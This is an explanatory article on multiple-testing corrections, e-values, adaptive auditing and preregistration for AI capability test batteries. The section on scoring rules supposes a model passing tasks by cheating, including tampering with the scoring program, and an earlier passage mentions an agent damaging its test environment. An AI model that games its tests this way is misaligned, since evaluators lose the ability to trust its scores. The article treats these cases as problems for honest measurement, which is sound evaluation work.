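If the withdrawal has nothing to do with the results, the evaluator can correct for the five remaining tests. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% for every set of tests that might have remained, so the average rate over those sets is also at most 5%. Holm's procedure then rejects all five null hypotheses, A to E, instead of only A and B.

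The same calculation is invalid if the evaluator dropped F, G and H because their p-values were large. With eight independent tests and no real gains, an evaluator who always drops the three tests with the largest p-values and corrects for the remaining five gets a false positive 7.7% of the time.

Results can unintentionally influence how many tests are counted. People tend to look for faults in a test when its result surprises them. If they check only the tests on which the new model failed to improve, faulty tests that show a gain will stay in the battery. The evaluator can avoid this by checking all eight tests before seeing any scores, or by having someone who hasn't seen the scores do it. A run may also crash because the model is capable, for example when an agent damages the test environment. In that case, whether the result is missing depends on what the evaluator is trying to measure.

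When in doubt, the evaluator can keep the missing tests in the count and give each a p-value of 1. This p-value is valid because it never leads to a rejection. Holm's procedure then rejects A and B, as it did with all eight results.

Under the every-test rule, giving a missing test a p-value of 1 means the evaluator can't approve the model. This is the right outcome, because the missing test may be the only one on which the model is dangerous. Extra tests never raise the false approval rate under this rule, but leaving out a test that the model failed can raise it from 5% to 100%.

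### Unreported tests

Suppose a model has made no real gain on any of 20 independent tests, and its developer publishes only the eight with the smallest p-values. A reader who applies Bonferroni's threshold for eight tests will find at least one false positive 12% of the time.

A reader who doesn't know the total number of tests can still work out how many a result would survive. Under Bonferroni's correction, a p-value of p remains significant as long as the total number of tests is at most 0.05/p. This is its break-even count:

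| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Break-even count | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Test A's result would survive four unreported tests in addition to the eight reported ones, but not five. Holm's procedure rejects B's null hypothesis with eight tests, but a single unreported test with a larger p-value would reverse that. The exact number of tests hardly matters for very strong results, since a p-value of 0.00001 would survive 5,000 tests.

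The break-even count protects only against exaggerated claims of a gain. A developer who wants a model to look safe has an incentive to hide the tests that found a gain, and no calculation on the published p-values can recover those results. A public registry of planned tests can at least show that some are missing.

If the evaluator or reader can state a maximum number of tests, they can correct for that number. With a maximum of 20, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and none of A to H is significant. If all 20 tests had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the max-statistic threshold would be about 0.0041 and A would narrowly pass, but nobody can estimate the correlation of tests without their data.

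### Tests added later

An evaluator may add a test when a new threat emerges or a better benchmark appears. It is tempting to judge each new test at 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far, so that the first has a threshold of 0.05, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0167. For independent tests with no real gains, the chance of at least one false positive after n tests is then

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{0.05}{k}\right),$$

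which is 13% after eight tests, 17% after 20 and 23% after 100. It eventually approaches 100%, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, although it takes over 500,000 tests to pass 50%.

The evaluator could instead rejudge all the tests at the new threshold each time a test is added, and withdraw any claim that no longer meets it. If the results do not influence when the evaluator stops adding tests, the final report has an error rate of at most 5%. But the chance that at least one report in the series contains a false positive is still 17% after 20 tests, and withdrawing a claim may not undo its effects.

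A better solution is to spend the 0.05 over a fixed order. The k-th test gets the level

$$\alpha_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}\times 0.05,$$

which is 0.0304 for the first test, 0.0076 for the second, 0.0034 for the third and so on. All the levels together, for an unlimited number of tests, add up to 0.05. By the same argument as for Bonferroni's correction, the family-wise error rate is at most 5% whatever the correlation, and the evaluator never needs to know the total.

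The result depends heavily on the order of the tests. In the order A to H, the evaluator rejects A and B. In the reverse order, A comes last with a level of 0.0005, and the evaluator rejects nothing. The levels don't have to fall this fast. An evaluator with eight planned tests could test each at a level of 0.005 and reserve the remaining 0.01 for later additions. Test A would then be significant in any order, and the reserve would reduce power relatively little.

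Passing the level of each rejected test to the next test, as in the graphical procedures, recovers more power. When the evaluator rejects A, A's 0.0304 goes to B, which then has a level of 0.038. When the evaluator rejects B, the whole 0.038 goes to C. The evaluator rejects A to E in this order, and the error rate is still at most 5% at any correlation. In the reverse order, the evaluator still rejects none.

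All of this assumes that each new test has a valid p-value. If the evaluator adds a test because A looked promising, and the new test reuses A's items, the luck that improved A's result will also improve the new test's result. A test that the evaluator chooses in light of earlier results needs fresh items.

### Long series of tests

Under the spending rule, the 20th test has a level of only 0.00008, so the rule is a poor choice for someone who tests every new model version for years. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two methods for such a series, LOND and LORD, which control the false discovery rate instead. According to the paper, no earlier work had guaranteed such control when researchers must decide on each test before seeing the next.

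LOND multiplies each level in the spending sequence by one more than the number of rejections so far. In the example, A's level is 0.0304, B's is 2 × 0.0076 = 0.0152 and C's is 3 × 0.0034 = 0.0101. C's p-value of 0.012 is slightly too high for rejection. LORD instead restarts the sequence of levels after each rejection. Both methods have more power when the tests most likely to reject come first.

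The guarantees depend on how the tests are related. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves control for a wide class of such rules if the p-value of each true null hypothesis is independent of all the other p-values, and gives further conditions for dependent p-values. Comparisons of several model versions with one shared baseline sample don't meet the independence condition.

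*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) proposes a modification for researchers who know an upper bound on the number of tests. With a sequence as steep as the one above, knowing the bound helps little. If the 0.05 is spread over only 20 tests, the first level rises from 0.0304 to 0.0313.

### Stopping when a result looks good

The number of items can also be uncertain, because testing is expensive and evaluators want to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calculates that 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five runs per item require a million calls to a single model.

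With an ordinary p-value, each look at the accumulating results is another chance of a false positive. Patra and Jha simulated a study with two equal groups of up to 1,000 people and checked the results after every ten people per group. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 19.5% of studies by the time each group had 100 people, and in 37.6% over all 100 looks. If the looks continued without limit, a false positive would be practically certain.

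If an evaluator stops testing for a reason unrelated to the results, the usual analysis is still valid. For example, an evaluator whose money runs out after 150 items can analyse those 150 as usual. This does not apply if the money ran out because one model's successful attacks took longer, since the stopping point then depends on the results.

An evaluator who knows in advance when they will look at the results can use a group-sequential design, which sets a stricter threshold for each look. One of Patra and Jha's examples uses thresholds of about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end, for an overall error rate of 5%. That error rate is guaranteed only for the planned looks.

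Adaptive designs from clinical trials are more flexible. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe a simple version with two stages. The researcher rejects after the first stage if its p-value P₁ is at most α₁, and otherwise rejects after the second if P₁ × P₂ is at most c. For an error rate of 5%, the two constants have to satisfy

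$$\alpha_1+c\,\ln(1/\alpha_1)=0.05.$$

If α₁ is 0.01, c is 0.0087. Test F's p-value of 0.12 would then be inconclusive, but the evaluator could run F again on new items and reject if the second p-value were at most 0.0087/0.12 = 0.072. They could choose the number of new items after seeing the first result, but they have to choose both constants before the first stage. This calculation uses the full 5% on F alone.

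### E-values

E-values allow an evaluator to look at any time without planning the looks. An e-value is a non-negative number E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator rejects at the 5% level when E is 20 or more. The proof, by Markov's inequality, is short. E is at least 20 whenever the evaluator rejects and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least 20 times the probability of rejection. If the null hypothesis is true, then

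$$20\times P(E\ge 20)\le \mathrm{E}[E]\le 1,$$

and the probability of a false positive is at most 1/20.

An e-value can also be read as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. In test A, only the 43 items on which the two models differ are informative. If the new model is no more capable, each of these is at most as likely to be a gain as a loss. The evaluator might bet that 70% will be gains. The money is then multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for each gain and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for each loss. With gains and losses equally likely, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. After 30 gains and 13 losses, the e-value is

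$$1.4^{30}\times 0.6^{13}=31.6,$$

which is enough to reject on test A alone. The result depends on the bet, though. If the evaluator had bet on 60% gains, the e-value would be 13, and for 80% it would be 8.9. They can change the bet during the test, but only for items whose results they haven't seen.

If each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before, the product also has an expected value of at most 1. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, including when the e-value first reaches 20. Whatever stopping rule they use, the expected e-value when they stop is at most 1, and a sequence with this property is called an e-process. Markov's inequality then applies again, so if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This result is known as Ville's inequality. As Brannath and Fischer explain, the evaluator can also continue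 after an inconclusive result by multiplying in the e-value of a later experiment.

The e-value has lower power than an ordinary test with its sample size fixed in advance. If test A's gains and losses had arrived in a steady mix, the e-value would have reached 20 after about 174 items, while the ordinary test would have needed only about 78.

In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-process gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. When there was a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it had detected the effect in only 48% of studies by 400 people per group, and in 92% by 1,000 per group. An ordinary test planned for 400 people per group has 81% power to detect the same effect.

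Some of this loss comes from the threshold of 20, which has to cover the worst case. In *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that Markov's bound is exact for an e-value that equals 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. They show that evaluators can use a lower threshold when they know how smooth the e-value's distribution is under the null hypothesis. If the slope of its density never exceeds 1, their formula gives a threshold of 11.3 for a single e-value. Evaluators will rarely know this much about a complicated test.

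### Combining e-values from several tests

The average of several e-values is an e-value however correlated the tests are, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Multiplying e-values is valid for independent tests or successive evidence, but not in general for correlated tests. Suppose an e-value is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1. If the evaluator multiplies it by an exact copy of itself, the product is 400 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The product's expected value is 20, so it is not an e-value.

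An evaluator who has only p-values can convert them. One valid conversion is 0.5/√p, whose average is exactly 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. The example gives:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| E-value | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average e-value is 3.4, far below the threshold of 20, so it doesn't support the claim that the new model is more capable at something. The Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.032 does support it. Converting p-values to e-values loses a lot of evidence, since a single p-value has to be 0.000625 or lower to give an e-value of 20. There is little reason to convert them for a fixed battery with one planned analysis.

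The product of the eight e-values is about 1,360, which would be overwhelming evidence if the tests were independent. But at a correlation of 0.5, the product's expected value is infinite even when no capability has improved, so it is not a valid e-value.

To identify which capabilities improved, the evaluator can use e-Holm, a form of closed testing that judges each combination of tests by the average of its e-values. If the other seven tests each had an e-value of 1, test A would need an e-value of 153 to count as an improvement. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to leaderboards updated after every new run. The method limits the chance of reporting even one false difference between any two models across all updates, however the comparisons are correlated. On GSM8K, a set of school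 mathematics problems, it separated 41 of 45 pairs of models after two complete runs, using 67% fewer runs than the best competing method. The claims cover performance only on the particular items tested.

E-values can also control the false discovery rate however the tests are correlated. The e-BH procedure orders the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least 20m/k, and rejects the null hypotheses for the first k. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies e-BH when an experimenter chooses which hypothesis to test next based on earlier results. Its method controls the rate no matter when the experimenter stops, and it never withdraws a rejection.

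For a series of tests with no fixed end, Xu and Ramdas (2023) propose e-LOND in *Online multiple testing with e-values*. It uses LOND's levels but rejects when the e-value is at least 1 divided by the level. The proof holds for any correlation between the tests. If test k follows R earlier rejections, its level is (R + 1)α_k, and a false rejection adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share of rejections. The test rejects only if its e-value, E_k, is at least 1/((R + 1)α_k), so the addition is at most α_k × E_k. When the null hypothesis is true, E_k has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected addition is at most α_k. The α_k add up to 0.05, so the expected false share is at most 0.05.

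These guarantees greatly reduce power in small families of tests. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with 20 independent outcomes, three with real effects, Benjamini-Hochberg detected 1.54 real effects on average, while two versions of e-BH detected 0.43 and 0.62. With 20 tests, e-BH rejects nothing unless, for some k, at least k of the e-values reach 400/k. One e-value of 400 would be enough, as would four of 100.

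### Auditing where failures seem likely

E-values are more useful when the evaluator decides what to test next during the audit. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who looks for a failure mode, meaning a reasonably common type of input on which the system's accuracy is below some limit. The auditor may change the type of input at every step and stop at any time.

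The procedure tests two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's is that their search will have found one by the time they have checked m cases, and will stay on inputs below the limit from then on. In each round, the auditor:

1. chooses a type of input, draws a case from it at random and scores the answer;
2. multiplies the e-value against the model's null hypothesis by a factor that rises with failures and falls with successes;
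3. after m cases, also updates a second e-value, against the auditor's null hypothesis, which rises with successes;
4. stops when either e-value reaches 20.

If the limit is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 55%, each failure multiplies the first e-value by 0.45/0.15 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. Six failures and eight successes bring it to about 22, which is enough to conclude that a failure mode exists. The calculation doesn't depend on how many input types the auditor tried, because under the model's null hypothesis a bet against any of them multiplies the e-value by at most 1 on average.

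The two tests need no correction because, as in an equivalence test, their null hypotheses can't both be true, though both can be false. If the system has a failure mode that the auditor's search misses, the audit will tend to end in a pass. That pass is statistically correct, but it shows only that this particular search is not finding failures. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass is informative about the whole system only if the search would eventually find any existing failure mode and m is large.

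The main experiment uses 448 science questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. It simulates the system's accuracy, with a limit of 85% and, in three of the four conditions, a weakness in chemistry. Each condition had 100 audits of up to 250 questions each. Searches that learned from earlier answers detected the weakness much more often than searches with a sampling plan fixed in advance, which often passed the system despite its weakness. In the best case, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reach a conclusion after 15 to 25 questions.

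Zhou and colleagues report that no method raised a false alarm when the simulated system had no failure mode. Zero false alarms in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The check was also fairly easy, because chemistry accuracy in that condition was 92% to 96%, well above the limit. The proof therefore supports the 5% guarantee more strongly than the simulation does.

They also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the 83% limit. The learning search sampled less accurate categories more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). Results on a set of bird photographs were similar.

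An evaluator could use the same idea to find out whether a new model is more capable at anything. They would draw each new item from whichever of A to H looked most promising, or from a test they had just thought of, and multiply the e-value by 1.4 for a gain or 0.6 for a loss. The total number of tests would not matter. But an e-value of 20 would support only the claim that the model had improved somewhere, and the evaluator would need a separate analysis to identify which capability had improved.

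### What e-values cannot repair

The savings from early stopping depend on the size of the difference between the models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that close models may need almost the full set of items. Stopping points also vary between runs, which *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) describes as a possible problem for reproducibility. If the evaluator stops when the gain looks large, the simple average of the results so far tends to overstate the gain.

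When an evaluator uses e-values and five items belong to one simulated attack, the bet has to be on the attack as a whole, because the first item's result changes the odds for the other four. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets on whole episodes and does not rely on shuffling the order to remove the dependence within an episode. Gao and colleagues warn that repeated runs are not independent either, even with different random seeds, if they share a cache or a source of randomness in the scoring.

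Bias is more dangerous when an evaluator can keep testing indefinitely. Suppose a biased judge makes 55% of the differing items look like gains when the true share is 50%. In the bet on 70% gains, each differing item then multiplies the e-value by an average of 0.55 × 1.4 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.04 instead of 1. After 100 differing items, the expected e-value is about 50, even though the new model is no more capable.

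E-values don't protect against undisclosed results. If a developer runs 20 independent audits with no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches an e-value of 20 can be as high as 64%, and the developer could publish only that one. If the developer discloses all 20, a reader can average them, and the failed audits lower the average. Hidden e-values could all be close to zero, so a published e-value of E guarantees an average of at least 20 only if the total number of audits was at most E/20. Test A's 31.6 doesn't meet this condition if there was even one hidden audit, because the average could then be as low as 15.8.

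## Fixing the battery in advance

The eight p-values in the running example gave between zero and five rejections, depending on the correction. An evaluator who chose the correction after seeing them could report almost any number in that range, and the 5% error rate would no longer apply. An error rate describes how often a procedure goes wrong over many repetitions, so the evaluator has to fix the whole procedure before seeing the results.

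Even choosing between scoring rules after seeing the results can raise the false positive rate. Suppose eight independent tests each have two defensible scoring rules, and the two rules' test statistics have a correlation of 0.8 when the new model is no better. An evaluator who applies Bonferroni's correction for eight tests, but uses whichever score gives the smaller p-value on each test, will make at least one false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. A preregistration prevents this only if it settles every choice that could change a p-value or the conclusion.

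### What the plan has to settle

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a preregistration template for behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or answer psychologists' questions. Most of the template also applies to test batteries. Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try hundreds and report one. To show how much results can vary, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question content and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or an effect in the opposite direction.

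Under the template, researchers record the exact version of each model, because "GPT-4" could mean any of several, and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. They also record every prompt word for word, the temperature, the limits on tokens and time, and the rule for retries. For a battery, they also need to record the list of tools and the number of attempts per item. A report that a model passed an item means little without the number of attempts, because a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time.

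The plan names every test item, or the pool of items and the random seed used to select from it. It also has to disclose any pilot work. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has not necessarily done anything wrong, as Vaccaro points out, but may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected result. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by tuning prompts on items outside the battery.

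The statistical part of the plan states the null hypothesis of each test, the formula for its p-value, the unit that counts as independent, the family of tests, the decision rule and the correction for multiple testing. It also fixes the number of items and when testing stops. A good way to find gaps is to write the analysis code first and run it on made-up results, including some crashed runs and a missing test. The plan is incomplete if writing or running the code requires a decision that isn't in it.

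Vaccaro cites early evidence from the social sciences that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration would produce this pattern if it reduces selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### Scoring rules and failed runs

Scoring rules need the most detail because they can move a result much further than sampling error. Suppose a model passes 90 of 200 tasks, but gets 30 of those passes by cheating. Its score is 45% if they count as passes and 30% if they count as fails, while the standard error is only about 3.5 points. If the developer had promised extra safeguards above 40%, the rule for scoring cheating would determine whether it had to add them.

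An evaluator could reasonably count cheating as either a failure or a success. A model that tampers with the scoring program has not done the task, but it has shown a skill that may itself be dangerous. The evaluator can report both scores, provided they specify in the plan which one the decision depends on.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and passes back its answers, can also change the score. For example, a model may do better on a long task if the harness keeps notes on what the model has already tried. An evaluator comparing a model with its predecessor therefore needs to use the same harness for both, while an evaluator estimating the most an attacker could achieve should probably use the best harness available.

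A run can also fail because the model refuses, runs out of time or gives an answer that the scoring program cannot read, or because the server crashes. Leaving failed runs out favours whichever model fails more often, and counting them as wrong penalises it. Either may be right, depending on whether the claim is about what the model can do or what a user would get from it, but the evaluator has to choose before seeing which model the choice helps.

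### How many items each test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the per-item score differences between the two models, and δ the smallest gain that the evaluator wants to detect. With n items, the standard error is σ/√n. A one-sided test at level α rejects when the observed gain is more than z_α standard errors above zero, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

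$$\delta=(z_\alpha+0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\left(\frac{(z_\alpha+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

At a significance level of 0.05, z_α is 1.645 and the sum in brackets is 2.49. At Bonferroni's level for eight tests, 0.00625, z_α is 2.50 and the sum is 3.34. Since σ and δ are the same in both cases, the corrected test needs (3.34/2.49)² = 1.8 times as many items. In test A, σ is 45.7 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 8 points takes about 202 items without the correction and 364 with it. Those 364 items are also enough for Holm's procedure, because its thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's.

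The evaluator has to estimate σ before the run. For pass-or-fail items, σ² is the share of items on which the two models differ, minus δ². The models differed on 21.5% of the items in test A. If they differed on 30%, the corrected test would need 512 items instead of 364. Clustering can increase the required number of items even more. In the version of test A with 40 attack scenarios, the standard error was 1.7 times as large, so the evaluator would need nearly three times as many items.

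When the total number of items is limited, each additional test makes the threshold stricter and leaves fewer items for the others. With 1,600 items like those in test A, the power to detect an 8-point gain on any one test is:

| Number of tests | Items per test | Bonferroni threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 0.0125 | 90% |
| 8 | 200 | 0.00625 | 49% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.0025 | 11% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.00125 | 3% |

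A battery of eight tests leaves out the other skills, but it can still detect a gain more often than a full battery, even when the evaluator chooses the eight at random. Suppose there are 20 dangerous skills with one test for each, and the new model has gained 8 points at exactly one of them, but the evaluator doesn't know which. Running all 20 tests detects the gain 11% of the time. Eight tests chosen at random have a 40% chance of including the right one and, if it is included, a 49% chance of detecting the gain, or 20% overall. That is still poor, and the evaluator needs more items.

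The long battery is better at detecting large gains. If the model had gained 25 points at one skill and the two models differed on 35% of the items in that skill's test, 20 tests of 80 items each would detect the gain 91% of the time. Eight tests chosen at random would detect it at most 40% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to decide the smallest gain that matters before choosing how many tests to run.

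The evaluator can sometimes shorten a battery without dropping a skill by merging two tests that measure nearly the same thing and would lead to the same safeguards. The merged test has twice as many items, and the family has one fewer test. However, the evaluator can no longer tell from a rejection which of the two kinds of task improved.

### A specimen plan

With 400 items per test instead of 200, a plan for the battery in the running example might look like this:

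| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact versions named in the annex, with the developer's safeguards switched off in both. |
| Prompts, tools and attempts | The prompts in the annex, a command line and a web browser. One attempt per item, with a limit of two hours. |
| Pilot work | Twelve prompts tried on 30 items that are not in the battery. |
| Tests and items | Tests A to H, with the 400 separate items per test listed in the annex. |
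| Scoring | A program marks each item pass or fail. Two people who do not know which model they are looking at check every pass for cheating. A pass obtained by cheating counts as a fail. |
| Failed runs | The evaluator repeats a run once if the server crashed. Refusals, unreadable answers, timeouts and second crashes count as fails. |
| Null hypotheses | On each test, the new model's true pass rate is no higher than its predecessor's. |
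| Analysis | A one-sided exact McNemar test for each of A to H. |
| Family, correction and rule | Holm's procedure over all eight tests at 0.05. The report claims a gain on each test that rejects and on no other. A missing test gets a p-value of 1. |
| Sample size and stopping | 400 items give about 80% power against an 8-point gain if the models differ on about 21.5% of items. Nobody looks at the results before all the runs are complete. |
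| Other analyses | Scores with cheating counted as passes, and anything else not listed here, appear as exploratory. |

The 400 items are slightly more than the 364 from the formula because the exact test is a little stricter than the normal approximation. If this run produced the p-values in the running example, the evaluator could claim gains on A and B. They would also have to publish the results of C to H, and could not switch to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to claim gains on C and D.

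### A large preregistered study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and tries it on a large scale. The study tests whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work into several steps or calls. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unnecessary refusals.

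Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112.

The plan set an equivalence margin of two percentage points in either direction. Three comparisons with direct answers, corrected by Holm's procedure, were the main tests:

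| Setup | Safe responses | Difference from direct answers | Adjusted p-value | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | 0.017 | yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | 0.017 | yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | below 0.001 | no |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each had a statistically significant effect that was too small to matter by the study's own standard. Their 90% intervals ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points and from −1.37 to −0.28 points, respectively. With a margin of one point, neither effect would have counted as too small to matter, so someone choosing the margin after seeing the results could have reached either conclusion.

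Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the two-point margin. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by just 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The power calculation assumed 500 questions for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, which gives 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points without a correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all 72 combinations would raise the detectable drop to about nine points.

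The loss under map-reduce also comes partly from question format. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, most of the sub-questions no longer contained the answer options. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A plan made in advance can control the error rate of a comparison, but it doesn't guarantee that the score measures safety.

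### Where the study departed from its plan

Gringras's plan lists 29 analytic choices that could affect the results, such as which model acts as judge and how to shorten long responses. Gringras planned to repeat the analysis under roughly 1,000 to 2,000 combinations. The paper's main check varies only three choices, in 18 combinations, and a broader exploratory check varies nine, in 384. In the main check, map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 combinations, and ReAct did in 12. This is good evidence that the map-reduce result does not depend on those three choices, but most of the 29 remain untested.

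The paper lists other departures from its plan. Gringras replaced the planned statistical model, added a sixth language model and restricted the main analysis to short contexts. A configuration error halved the planned output limit for the scaffolds. Most seriously, the registered sycophancy questions asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, and so did not test sycophancy. Gringras added suitable questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison. The plan did not prevent this mistake, but without a registered plan readers could not have seen that the test had changed.

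The choice of scoring method could have reversed some findings. For the benchmark on unnecessary refusals, the plan called for an AI judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. A change that Gringras calls "DeepSeek boundary softening" was −14.2 points with the program and +3.6 with the judge. The estimated rate at which sub-tasks leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

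The results also depended on how the analysis treated unreadable answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if such answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the analysis left them out.

Gringras built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the analysis shrinks the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points. That effect remains clearly significant, but the two small effects do not. An independent team using software built with a different model would need to repeat the study to rule out subtler advantages for Opus.

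### Following up unexpected findings

Evaluators who preregister can still investigate dangers they had not planned to look for, which may include some of the worst. The preregistration only requires them to label such findings as exploratory and to test them again before making a claim with a stated error rate.

Suppose the evaluator runs the specimen plan, then sorts the items into 20 kinds of task and finds a gain on one kind with a p-value of 0.01. If the 20 results are independent and nothing has improved, at least one p-value will be this small 18% of the time. The evaluator then writes a second plan with a single test and collects new items of that kind. If the gain was luck, the new test will reject at most 5% of the time, however many patterns the evaluator looked at before.

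The evaluator should plan the second test around a smaller gain than the first result showed, because they picked that result for its size. If each stage allows a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one across both stages can reach 10%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the evaluator has to reserve part of it for the follow-up in the first plan. The developer can restrict the model as a precaution while the follow-up runs, since waiting for confirmation could do far more harm than a few weeks of unneeded safeguards.

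The items have to be new, but a plan to use new items is not always carried out. Gringras registered a follow-up experiment that was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 of its questions also appear in the main study. Gringras also did not run the registered tests, and rightly presents the results as descriptive only.

### Changes during testing

A plan may also become impossible to follow if the model changes. In Gringras's study, 2,000 sycophancy responses that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the analysis excludes them. If a developer replaces a model after tests A to D and the evaluator runs E to H on the replacement, neither version has a full set of results. The final claim should rest on all eight tests of the version that the developer intends to release.

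If the plan has to change, the evaluator can write a dated amendment recording the reason and who had seen which results. A change does not affect the error rate if it is made before anyone has seen a score, or if it is made later by someone who still has no access to the scores and for a reason unrelated to them. If the person making the change knows the results, the evaluator should report the original analysis next to the new one and treat the new one as exploratory.

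The plan also needs a rule for repeated submissions. Under the every-test rule, a model that is exactly at the limit on one test and far below it on the rest has a 5% chance of approval. If the developer submits the model five times, with fresh items each time and small changes that leave the danger the same, the chance of at least one approval rises to 23%. The plan can limit the number of submissions or divide the 5% among them, and the final report should state how many there were.

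### Keeping a plan secret

A developer may use a published plan to train for the tests, and a list of dangerous tasks may help attackers. The evaluator can instead keep the full plan in a private file and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one word produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. When the evaluator later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one. Including a long random string in the file stops outsiders from using the hash to confirm guesses about the contents.

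A seal proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. An evaluator could seal ten plans, each naming a different main test at the 0.05 level, and reveal only one whose test came out statistically significant. If the tests were independent and there were no real gains, at least one would be significant about 40% of the time. A third party therefore has to keep count of the plans, and ideally read them.

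Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar in their January 2026 paper on harmful capability uplift. They want national AI institutes, such as those in the United States and the United Kingdom, to run access-controlled registries in which independent reviewers examine the methods before data collection begins. Their proposal covers experiments with human participants, but the case for registering batteries is at least as strong, because a battery costs much less to repeat without disclosure.

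Other proposals concern the published report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For full marks, a report must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous capability or its absence, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after the run. It must also state which results would have changed the overall conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Developers can omit sensitive details if an independent party sees and vouches for them.

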